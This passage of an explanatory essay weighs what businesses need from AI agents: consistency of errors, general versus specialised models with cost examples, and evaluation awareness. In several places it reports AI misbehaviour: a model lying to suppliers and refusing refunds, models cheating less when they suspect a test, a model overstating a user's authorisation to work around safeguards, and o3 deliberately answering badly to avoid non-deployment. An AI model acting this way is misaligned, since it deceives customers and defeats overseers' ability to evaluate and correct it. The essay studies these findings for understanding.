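Some models' results also vary less than others' from one simulated year to the next. On Andon Labs' leaderboard, Claude Opus 5's average has a margin of ±$2,094, or about 19%. GPT-5.6 Terra ranks tenth with an average of $7,343, but its margin is only ±$373, or about 5%. Each average covers five runs, so these margins are rough. A buyer might still reasonably prefer a smaller but steadier income.

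Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this kind of variation in models' mistakes. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They started from a standard formula in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers spread around their own average. They define error-incoherence as variance's share of the total:

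error-incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, while a score of 1 means its answers are right on average and all the error comes from their spread.

**Example – Two forecasts of a delivery time**

A load of oak will take ten days to arrive. The furniture company repeatedly asks an old model for a forecast, and half the answers are 12 days and half are 16. The average is 14, so the bias is 4 and the squared bias is 16. Each answer is two days from the average, so the variance is 4. The total error is 16 + 4 = 20, and error-incoherence is 4/20, or 20%.

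A new model answers 10 days half the time and 12 days the other half. Its average is 11, so the squared bias and the variance are both 1. The total error is only 2, but error-incoherence is 1/2, or 50%.

The new model's answers are closer to the truth and to each other, but it is still more "incoherent" on this measure because its bias has fallen faster than its variance.

In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs to fix, and questions about how an AI would behave in risky situations. Each model generally attempted each question at least 30 times. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula based on probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

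Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took, in every setting where the researchers measured it. Because harder questions need more reasoning, they also compared attempts at the same question. When they split these attempts at the median length, the longer half had considerably higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget had a much weaker effect, slightly lowering error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

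Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of general-knowledge questions. Their error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

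### Objections to calling this incoherence

Critics quickly objected to the name. In everyday use, an incoherent agent is confused or works against itself. But a model that almost never makes a mistake can have very high error-incoherence if its few mistakes differ from one another, while a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything has none. The measure can also count sensible variety as variance, such as the unpredictable bluffing that good poker requires.

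Another objection is that the questions might explain the link with reasoning length. Hard questions cause more scattered mistakes, so variance makes up more of the error even if the model's aims are no less stable. Comparing attempts at the same question partly controls for this. But one critic pointed out that a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the available answers, while a long one can lead to nearly any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of how the question is built, not because the model's aims become less stable.

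Critics also thought the researchers made too much of the results on size, since error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as size increased in most experiments.

The researchers conceded part of this. One replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researchers also acknowledged that the study did not cover how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors in a single run are related. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and Hägele and colleagues call its relationship with intelligence inconsistent in their revised blog post.

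They stand by the finding about reasoning length and still think future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of an aim nobody trained into the system. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They make an exception for badly chosen goals that developers train into a system, which could produce very consistent failures.

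The study's main contribution to the question of what buyers need is a method for separating the mistakes an agent repeats from those that vary from one attempt to the next, which call for different remedies. The study doesn't show that a capable agent will forget its aim halfway through a job, because it measured differences between attempts rather than changes of aim within one.

### What repeatable results are worth

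A company can reduce scattered errors by asking several times. If it averages E independent answers, the bias stays the same and the variance falls to

variance / E

If the furniture company averages four forecasts from the new model in the example, the variance drops from 1 to 0.25 and the total error from 2 to 1.25. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to science questions, and the variance fell as expected. Averaging works for forecasts but not for most actions. For example, a company can't combine four payments to a supplier into one average payment after sending them.

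Two copies of the agent could instead read each invoice and send any disagreement to a clerk. Suppose the agent misreads 2% of invoices. If the errors are random and independent, both copies will misread the same invoice only about 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02). If the agent always misreads the same 2%, perhaps because one supplier prints its totals in pale grey, the second copy will catch none of them.

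Consistent mistakes are easier to work around than scattered ones because they follow a rule. Once someone notices that an agent misreads one supplier's invoices, the company can send all of that supplier's invoices to a clerk, and the others need no extra checking. A buyer therefore benefits from repeatable results mainly when it can find out what the repeated mistakes are.

The same consistency is a danger when many copies work at once, as in the July attack on Hugging Face. A firm with 50 employees can usually hope that some will object to a bad plan, but 50 copies of a very consistent agent may all accept it.

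### One set of preferences for everything

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for coherence across situations by asking language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes on unrelated subjects. They then fitted a single utility function to each model's answers, allowing for some randomness when two options were close. These functions predicted larger models' answers better than smaller models', and the larger models also had fewer preference cycles of the kind a money pump exploits. The researchers concluded that language models develop coherent values as they get larger.

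Critics replied that the pattern depends on how the questions are asked. If a model has to choose between saving an oak wood and funding an opera house, it will name one of them even if it has no real preference. It might express indifference if offered an option such as "neither matters more", and it might choose the other one if the question were worded differently.

The answers could also become more consistent because the models know more. A model that understands money will always take £100 over £50, and one that has read widely will know which disasters people consider worse. That knowledge would make its answers consistent without giving it an aim that it carries from one job to the next. To show that a model has such an aim, researchers would need to find the same preferences in what it does when given tools and a task.

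Models' behavior looks less unified. In competitive versions of the vending-machine test, Claude Opus 5.5 was neither consistently honest nor consistently ruthless. According to Andon Labs, it considered fixing prices with its rivals about 30 times and always decided against it, yet it lied to suppliers and refused customers their refunds.

A model may also behave differently when it believes someone is testing it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and the comparison covers one task, so peralice calls the results very tentative.

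A buyer does have reason to care about that kind of inconsistency. If the furniture company tests an agent on 50 old invoices and the agent recognises the test, it may not behave as well once it is paying real bills. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), another LessWrong post, uses the term "evaluation invariance" for how far a model behaves the same whether or not it believes someone is evaluating it. Anthropic already asks for this consistency in the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

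An AI model can behave consistently without having consistent preferences about the world. A company might use one model to pay invoices, answer customers and check designs for fire safety, and it would want the model to be honest and stay within its permissions in all three jobs. The model can follow these rules about how to work without a scale for comparing outcomes such as a late payment and a scratched table, because the company's managers make that comparison when they set priorities.

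The strongest argument for shared preferences comes from situations that no instruction covers. An agent with stable and familiar values might do something sensible there, and its users could predict roughly what. A company that uses an agent for a job such as paying invoices can get most of this benefit by telling the agent to stop and ask. An agent that has to act within seconds, or that works where nobody can answer, would need such values more.

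An agent's preferences can also affect work they shouldn't. Suppose the purchasing agent slightly favours suppliers from one country in every order, run and department. It would be more coherent than an agent without that preference, but the company would pay to have the preference removed.

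## Whether buyers want one general model or many specialised ones

The furniture company could use one model to pay invoices, answer customers and check designs for fire safety, or a separate model for each job. That choice is about how many kinds of task a model can handle, which is a different kind of flexibility from revising a plan when something goes wrong.

A system can revise its plans without being able to handle many subjects, or the reverse. A chess program recalculates its plan after every move but can only play chess. A chatbot may be able to discuss chess, fire safety and invoices, yet repeat a search that has already found nothing.

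Almost all unattended work requires an agent that can revise its plan. If the bank's website is down, the invoice agent has to try again later or find another way to pay. An agent that called a clerk whenever something unexpected happened would save very little time. The value of breadth is harder to judge. The accounts department doesn't need a model that knows Roman history, but it may still choose one that does if it reads invoices better or costs less.

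Some breadth helps an agent replan, because surprises often come from outside its job. For example, an agent that has only seen invoices may not know what to do with a letter saying a supplier is insolvent.

### What breadth saves and what it costs

Training a large model is expensive, and a general model spreads the cost over all its customers. Suppose training costs $1 billion and customers give the model 200 billion tasks before a newer one replaces it. The developer then has to recover half a cent from each task. If the developer spent as much on a model that only read invoices, and customers gave it 200 million tasks, it would have to recover $5 from each.

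Learning one skill can also make another easier to learn. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained very small networks on artificial puzzles. Each puzzle required the network to classify the number of ones among certain digits as odd or even. Four easy puzzles used four digits each, and a hard one used all 16. Of 40 networks trained on all five puzzles, 27 learned the hard one, while none of the 40 trained only on the hard puzzle learned it within two billion examples. The successful networks may have solved the easy puzzles first and then combined the answers. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text.

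A buyer of one general model also has only one system to connect to its files and one supplier to check.

A specialised model can be much smaller than a general one, so it is usually cheaper and faster to run. It is easier to test, because the buyer knows roughly what kinds of input it will get. It may also be more accurate if the work involves data that is rare in general models' training sets.

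Most specialised models start out as general ones. A company trains an existing model further on examples of its own work, which is called fine-tuning. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes how providers of general models can also earn money from specialised ones. They keep the model's parameters secret, run the fine-tuning on their own computers and charge for it, usually by the amount of data. They charge again each time the customer uses the model.

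### When a specialist pays for itself

The number of tasks a specialist must do to pay for itself is

break-even number of tasks = cost of tuning / (general model's cost per task − specialist's cost per task)

**Example – A software firm tunes a model for invoices**

A software firm checks invoices for 10,000 companies, each of which receives 300 a month. It pays 2 cents per invoice to use a general model. It could instead spend $500,000 tuning a specialised model that costs 0.5 cents per invoice.

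The specialised model pays for itself after about 33 million invoices ($500,000 / $0.015). The firm handles 3 million a month, so it would take about 11 months. The furniture company, which handles 300 a month, would need more than 9,000 years.

The general model's price may fall in the meantime:

| General model's price per invoice | Saving per invoice | Invoices needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
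| 2 cents | 1.5 cents | 33 million |
| 1 cent | 0.5 cents | 100 million |
| 0.75 cents | 0.25 cents | 200 million |
| 0.5 cents or less | None | It never breaks even |

If the price drops to 1 cent after six months, the firm will have saved $270,000 by then. After that it will save only $15,000 a month, so it will break even after about 21 months instead of 11.

New releases can also shorten a specialised model's useful life. If a better general model replaces the firm's specialised one after six months, the firm will have recovered only $270,000 of its $500,000. It would have needed 5.6 million invoices a month to break even in that time.

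A provider can also force the change. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI gave developers about three months' notice that it would shut down two versions of its GPT-5 chat models, according to its *Deprecations* page. In an email that a user quotes in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, OpenAI says that fine-tuned models will keep running only until it retires the models they are based on.

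According to the same email, OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, and existing customers can't start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. OpenAI launched the service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later said that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. Customers may now get good enough results by giving newer models better instructions, or the service may have earned OpenAI too little.

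Computing is often a small part of the cost of tuning. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites a case in which a two-hour run to fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters used about $3 of computing. At a saving of 1.5 cents per task, the run would pay for itself after 200 tasks. But in the same case, the effort of implementation was rated as high, because engineers had to fine-tune the model and deploy it. Most of the software firm's $500,000 would probably go on staff who collect examples, test the model and keep it running.

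Accuracy can matter more than the price of each task. If the specialised model made one extra mistake in every 1,000 invoices, and each mistake cost $15 to fix, the firm would lose the whole saving.

### Finance and medicine in 2023

The financial data company Bloomberg built its own large language model for finance. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes the model, which has 50 billion parameters and was trained on a collection that was about half financial documents and half general text. Bloomberg had been collecting financial documents for decades, and the vast majority of its uses for a language model were in finance. The researchers thought that general models couldn't replace specialised ones, but they included general text so that the model could do other work too.

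Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues compared its published results with those of OpenAI's general models and of small models that other researchers had trained for single tasks (*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, 2023). The scores below are out of 100. They are the percentage of correct answers for questions and, for the other tasks, an F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the right items and few wrong ones.

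| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether financial news and posts are positive or negative | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Classify headlines about commodities | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Find names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Identify how two names in a company filing are related | 47 | Not tested | 56 |
| Answer a series of questions about company figures | 76 | 43 | 61 |

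GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on three of the four tasks that both attempted, and its lead was largest on questions that required several reasoning steps. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI's models were larger, so the results don't show that financial training was useless.

The models trained for one task still did best on three of the five tasks, but they could fail badly on text unlike their training data. The one that scored 83 at finding names had been trained on similar financial agreements. The same kind of model scored only 17 when it was trained on text from outside finance.

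Results in medicine were similar. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) combined several ways of writing instructions for GPT-4, none of which relied on medical expertise. With these instructions, GPT-4 outperformed specialist models such as Google's Med-PaLM 2 on all nine sets of medical questions. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist methods. It also needed about a tenth as many calls to the model, so the specialist was not the more economical choice in this case.

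### How long a specialist keeps its lead

Tuning usually improves the model a developer starts with. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that two medical models, MedGemma-4B and BioMed-R1-8B, scored about 17% and 20% higher than the general models they came from. But Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the highest average score, and a smaller Qwen3 model beat several larger medical models.

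*Medmarks* (2026), a larger set of medical tests, also found that medical models generally did better than the general models they were built from. Its developers left out some other medical models because they were "severely outdated" and built from outdated general models. They expect that tuning the best general models for medicine would improve those too. A medical model can therefore outperform the general model it was built from and still be worse than a general model that buyers could get today.

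A general model from OpenAI also outperformed one the company had specialised. In 2024 OpenAI built o1-ioi for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI gave its general model o1 extra training on hard programming problems, had it write 10,000 solutions for each part of each problem, and used a hand-designed procedure to choose up to 50 to submit. The system scored 213 points. OpenAI later tested o3, a newer general model, on the same problems with the same submission limit. It scored 396 without the hand-designed procedure, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI had trained o3 with much more computing power than o1, so the comparison mostly shows how quickly progress in general models can overtake a specialised one.

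Developers still build specialised systems for coding contests. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes one designed for the 2026 olympiad. Before building it, the developers had a more general model correct its own answers over five rounds, which raised its score from 304 to 502 without new training. A company may therefore want to try a better harness for a general model before it pays for a specialised one.

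Specialised models seem to keep their advantage longest where the work is narrow and the answers are fixed. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), MedGemma, a medical model, was better than nearly all the general models at classifying specific psychiatric disorders. It did worse on open-ended work, such as writing care plans, where the best general models scored about 96% and MedGemma scored 82%. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found a similar pattern for medical images. Specialised models often did better on the types of scan they had trained on, but general models were a viable alternative for rarer types.

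### What companies run

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with the teams behind 20 agents that real users were using or trying out, and on a survey of the developers of 86 such agents. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 14 used general models without further training, and 17 used models whose developers keep the parameters secret.

One reason the teams gave was that tuning took a lot of work, which they had to repeat whenever the underlying model changed. Running costs also mattered less than the break-even example suggests, because even an expensive model cost very little compared with the doctors or senior engineers whose time it saved.

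Six teams used further training in at least some cases, and most of them combined the tuned model with a general one. Speed may be one motive, because three of the four teams with strict limits on response time had tuned a model. Another team tuned an open model for a large volume of maintenance work and could run it on computers the company already owned.

The sample is small, most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and the researchers found many participants through their own professional networks. They finished collecting data in November 2025, so they can't show how newer models have changed the choice.

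Ten of the 20 teams used more than one model, sometimes because an upgrade would have broken instructions written for the old one. Three combined a chemistry model with a general model that did the reasoning. Some of the most successful specialised models are scientific, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather. They were trained mostly on scientific data rather than ordinary text. A general model can use such models as tools without having the same skills.

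Intercom, which sells customer-service software, has tried both general and specialised models for its Fin agent. Fin originally ran on ChatGPT. Fortune (2024) reported that Intercom had switched to Anthropic's Claude after comparing the two, and that the Claude version resolved 51% of customers' questions on average. Intercom later trained its own model, Fin Apex 1.0. According to VentureBeat, Apex resolved 73.1% of questions without human help, compared with 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

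Intercom's Fin handles over two million conversations a week, so raising its resolution rate by two percentage points would resolve about 40,000 more. If each of those saved $5 of an employee's time, the gain would be worth $200,000 a week to Intercom's customers. Saving 1.5 cents per conversation would be worth only $30,000 a week.

All of these figures come from Intercom, which has an interest in them. Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* calls Apex the best, fastest and cheapest model for customer service, but the general models in its comparison are no longer the newest. Intercom has also had to keep improving its specialised model, and Fin now advertises a second version with 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than the first.

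### Small models inside larger agents

An agent can use different models for different steps. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, argues that agents should use small models for most of their work and large ones only when necessary. The researchers call a model small if it can run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant roughly one with under 10 billion parameters.

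"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" points out that most agents use only a narrow part of what a general model can do. An agent might extract the date and total from thousands of invoices a day, always returning them in the same format. A small model tuned for that format may do this just as well and make fewer formatting errors. The paper estimates that running a model with 7 billion parameters costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion.

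They also suggest that, to switch to small models, a company record the requests its agent sends to a large model, remove private information and group similar requests. The company then tunes a small model for each common group and repeats the process as the work changes. The small model can learn by imitating the large model's answers (distillation).

As a rule of thumb, this takes 10,000 to 100,000 examples. If each invoice provided one example, the furniture company would need nearly three years to collect 10,000. The software firm with 10,000 customers could collect that many in a few hours, so specialist models make much more sense for the makers of products than for most of their customers.

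The researchers estimated how many requests small models could take over in three open-source agents:

- MetaGPT, which imitates a software company: about 60%
- Open Operator, which automates office workflows: about 40%
- Cradle, which operates a computer from images of the screen: about 70%.

These are judgements about the agents' designs, not results of replacing the models. The share of requests may also exaggerate the savings. Suppose small models take over 60% of requests at a twentieth of the cost. The total bill falls by 57% if all requests cost the same, but by 19% if the 60% are easy requests that account for only 20% of the bill.

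Nvidia has a commercial interest in the subject. The paper's evidence includes several of the company's small models and its software for running models. However, Nvidia also sells chips to the data centres that run large models, so it isn't clear which outcome would earn it more. The researchers say the views are their own.

Some people object to specialised models because they think a larger model will always understand language better, even on a narrow task. Researchers who favour specialised models reply that agents break problems into parts so simple that this understanding adds little. But something still has to break the problem up correctly, and that may require a large model or a programmer.

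The other objection is that large providers can run their models more efficiently because requests from many customers keep their machines busy. The researchers accept that this could outweigh the savings in some cases. For example, a model that is 20 times cheaper on busy machines is only about twice as cheap if its own machines are idle 90% of the time.

*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also recommends using small models by default and large ones for complex reasoning, long documents and judgements that affect safety. Engineers call this routing. One of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already sends the simple parts of a job to smaller models and the difficult parts to more powerful ones.

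Routing works only if the system can identify difficult requests. A small model that was not trained on insolvency letters might treat one as an ordinary reminder and pay the bill. The Nvidia researchers themselves expect small models to struggle with unfamiliar errors and adaptive planning. A company that moves most of its general model's work to small models may therefore still need the general model to revise plans when something goes wrong.

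### Broad training and narrow work

A company may buy a general model but want an agent that works in only one field. Sixteen of the 20 agents in the interviews follow steps that their developers set out in advance, even though most of the teams use general models. One of these agents helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The product doesn't need the model's other abilities, which may include writing poetry or breaking into a server.

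Developers can make general models specialise through instructions and tools. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a simulated market in which AI agents compete in auctions to work on financial research questions. The researchers added a generalist with access to all four tools, expecting that it might take over, but the specialised agents kept winning auctions. The researchers think this was because the generalist's instructions, which had to cover many kinds of work, became broad and cautious. The result depends on the rules of one simulated market, but it shows that access to more tools doesn't automatically make an agent more competitive.

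Strong sales of general models are weak evidence that buyers want a model that can act across many domains. A company may buy a general model because it is the best at reading invoices. Carlsmith similarly expected developers to adapt one general planner to tasks that need no planning. Buyers may also get breadth from a collection of limited services like those Drexler describes.

However, the model keeps its other skills when a company puts it in a narrow product. The software firm might later give its invoice agent a web browser, and the agent could immediately do far more than read invoices. Someone outside the firm could also write a message that gets the agent to use those skills. Or the agent might use them without being asked when it gets stuck, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

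Removing the unused skills is difficult. Michaud and colleagues tried to remove a small network's ability to solve one puzzle by deleting the parts that another puzzle didn't need. The two abilities often shared parts. Even after the researchers deleted as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little more training often brought back some of the unwanted one. Extra training that pushed the network to rely on fewer parts made removal much more reliable. The networks were tiny, and results varied a good deal between them.

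A small model trained only to read invoices avoids much of this problem. But with routing, the unusual requests, which it can't handle, go to a general model. These would include the letter about the insolvent supplier, and might include an invoice that a fraudster had written to confuse the agent.

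## Whether useful work needs self-awareness

An agent that receives a fraudster's invoice is safer if it knows that it reads text from strangers and that it can send them money. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call this situational awareness, a system's skill at working out which facts apply to itself and its situation and using them to choose actions. The skill comes in degrees, and researchers can test it by watching what a system does, but it implies nothing about whether the system is conscious.

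### Knowledge with and without a use

A customer benefits from much of what an agent knows about itself, but not obviously from all of it:

| What the agent knows | What it might do in an accounts department | Does the customer benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Its tools | Ask a clerk to ring a supplier, because it can't | Yes |
| Its permissions | Leave a payment above its limit for a person | Yes |
| Its limits and uncertainty | Pass on a smudged total instead of guessing | Yes |
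| The effects of its own actions | Recognise a note in the file as its own | Yes |
| That it is in a test | Behave better than usual | Not obviously |
| How developers trained it | Aim for whatever used to earn a high score | Not obviously |
| What could end or replace it | Try to stay in use | Not obviously |

An agent's knowledge of the effects of its own actions is easy to overlook. Suppose a bank account holds £10,000 and the agent schedules a payment of £6,000. If it checks the balance before the payment clears, it still sees £10,000. Unless it takes its own action into account, it may schedule another £6,000 payment, bringing the total to more than the account holds.

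Some self-knowledge can help an agent do useful work. Claude Fable 5.1's knowledge stops at June 2026, and an agent that knows this will look up a tax rate that may have changed since. An agent that knows its session is about to end can save its notes.

Ngo and colleagues expect training to reward self-knowledge on many tasks. A model that can judge what it knows can answer with the right degree of confidence, and one that can judge its own abilities can choose a plan it is likely to complete. They warn that the same knowledge would help a model find flaws in the feedback its developers use to train it. It could then behave well most of the time and cheat only where it expected nobody to notice.

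### Whether models know their limits

Useful self-knowledge is still patchy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but invented facts slightly more often. In interviews, it often noted that it couldn't reliably observe its own workings.

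Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. In rare cases during internal use, Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar incidents made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. The model may have known its permissions in these cases and exceeded them anyway.

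Another way to test a model's self-knowledge is to ask it about answers it hasn't given yet. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models can predict how difficult a question will be for them, whether they will refuse it and what associations they will make. If these predictions were accurate, a buyer could use them to decide which jobs to send to a person.

### From questions about itself to spotting tests

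Early tests mostly asked models for facts. Ngo and colleagues gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 questions about its own design and training, and it answered 85% correctly. The broader Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues introduced in 2024, has over 13,000 questions in seven categories, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). Models have to report facts about themselves, recognise their own writing, follow instructions that depend on self-knowledge, and tell whether text comes from a test or from real use.

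Researchers still use the dataset, but later work concentrates on recognising tests, often called evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They showed each transcript to a model and asked it up to five questions about where the text came from. The transcript's score was

P(eval) = answers that indicate a test / questions asked

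They summarised each model's results with AUROC, which is roughly the chance that the model gives a random test transcript a higher score than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The 12 models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.89. The newest model had the highest AUROC in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

Those scores depend partly on the method. A fixed set of questions understated some models' ability by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model. Scores on the real-use transcripts also depended on which model had produced them, which accounted for about 11% of the variation. Every model rated Claude's transcripts the most like real use. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) raises the further concern that a model may simply remember a published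 benchmark from its training data.

A model with a good score can also be wrong most of the times it suspects a test at work. Suppose an agent suspects it is being tested in 80% of tests and 20% of real jobs. If one job in 1,000 is a test, only about one suspicion in 250 is correct. An agent that acted on every suspicion would treat a fifth of its real jobs as tests.

### Knowing and saying

Being able to spot a test when asked is different from thinking about tests unprompted. AI companies often measure the second by how frequently a model mentions a possible test in its written reasoning. According to Li and colleagues, this rate rose from 20% to 80% while Anthropic was training Claude Sonnet 4.5.

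In 2026, Anthropic reported the same tendency in newer models. It found in June that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. It also found significant rates of test awareness and reasoning about grading in Claude Mythos 5, which the model didn't always put into words. According to the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.8*, one measure showed more awareness in that model than in its recent predecessors and another showed less, though Anthropic seemed confident that the second was wrong.

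If a model rarely says it suspects a test, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. A simple probe of each model's internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign that it suspected a test. The prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were hardly more likely to make a model say it suspected one.

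A model's behavior also depends on which kind of test it suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* looked at Qwen3-32B's reasoning about potentially harmful requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries.

### A trait that nobody was paying for

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 became more aware of being tested during part of its training. This part was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though this part of the training had included no similar tasks.

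No customer had asked for this, so it is some of the best evidence that a trait can grow without demand. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that more recent training runs had shown similar increases. Customers rarely see the result. In samples of recent use, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about hidden oversight or grading in about 0.01% of its own staff's conversations with Codex and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies.

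Training may have rewarded self-awareness even though customers weren't paying for it. A model that works out what a hidden check will test can score higher on a programming task than one that only reads the instructions. OpenAI calls this "convergently useful reasoning" and found that it also increased on hard engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test it appeared more often while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

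OpenAI also found some evidence of a model reasoning about its own future. In one test, o3 learned that a high score on a set of questions would keep it from being deployed. The test checks for deliberately poor answers, and the released model misbehaved in 10.8% of samples, compared with 1.7% before safety training. OpenAI thinks the consequences for deployment were at least part of the model's motive. A customer gains nothing from a model that answers badly to stay in use. But the test showed the model those consequences, and a routine task like processing an invoice wouldn't.

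### Where test awareness comes from

If test awareness is a by-product of useful self-knowledge, one link between them is the ordinary question of who wrote a piece of text and why. An invoice agent that asks this about an email giving new bank details may conclude that a fraudster wrote it, or that a researcher did. In an online exchange over *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critic of the March 2026 report argued that any capable model will consider where its input came from. One of the report's two authors replied that it is still meaningfully different for a model to start reasoning about monitoring that its task never mentions.

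Training text about AI systems can also change how a model acts. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports that a model trained on descriptions of a fictional company's chatbot, with no examples of its replies, could then imitate the chatbot. Such text could help a model avoid common AI mistakes, or help it act as AI systems are known to act in tests.

But a model may not need much self-knowledge to spot a test. Li and colleagues' models were judging transcripts, which mostly requires knowing what tests look like. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) found that smaller models relied on the format of a prompt, while larger ones often reasoned about the context. Test awareness may depend more on a model's reading skill than on knowing its own tools or permissions. If so, a developer couldn't remove it by telling the agent less about itself.

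Some of it is also copied. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, followed an open model whose developers publish copies from each stage of training. They gave each copy the same 444 harmful requests and counted how often its reasoning mentioned a possible test:

- After it had learned to predict text, the rate was only about 1%.
- It rose sharply when the model learned to imitate example responses. Another model had written those examples, and 21% of the safety-related ones that Bharadwaj and Kirk checked mentioned a test.
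- It fell when the model learned from pairs of better and worse responses, few of which mentioned tests.
- It rose again during reinforcement learning, by about half on average.

A developer could remove the examples that mention tests, but this may not be enough. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes trying this. The rate still rose, even though the training run was very small. Bharadwaj and Kirk note that their results may not apply to the leading models, because OLMo's training is quite different.

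### Reducing one kind without the other

Researchers can suppress test awareness to some extent, but there is very little evidence about how this affects useful self-knowledge. Singh and Chaudhary removed test-like cues from prompts and altered the internal activity of the models they tested. Across 200 prompts that strongly suggested a test, this changed the models' behaviour about 71% of the time on average. The models were small, and a change in behaviour doesn't show that the models still knew their limits and permissions as well as before.

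*Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, describes a similar experiment that Anthropic ran on a much more capable model. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness, it cooperated modestly more with harmful instructions and misuse, but most other results changed little. The small effect on those other results suggests that the two kinds of knowledge are partly separate.

Anthropic saw two possible explanations for the increase in misuse. The model may have behaved well partly because it treated requests as tests, in which case customers never got the full benefit of that behavior. Or it may detect misuse partly by checking whether a request is a set-up, in which case suppressing that check removes something customers need.

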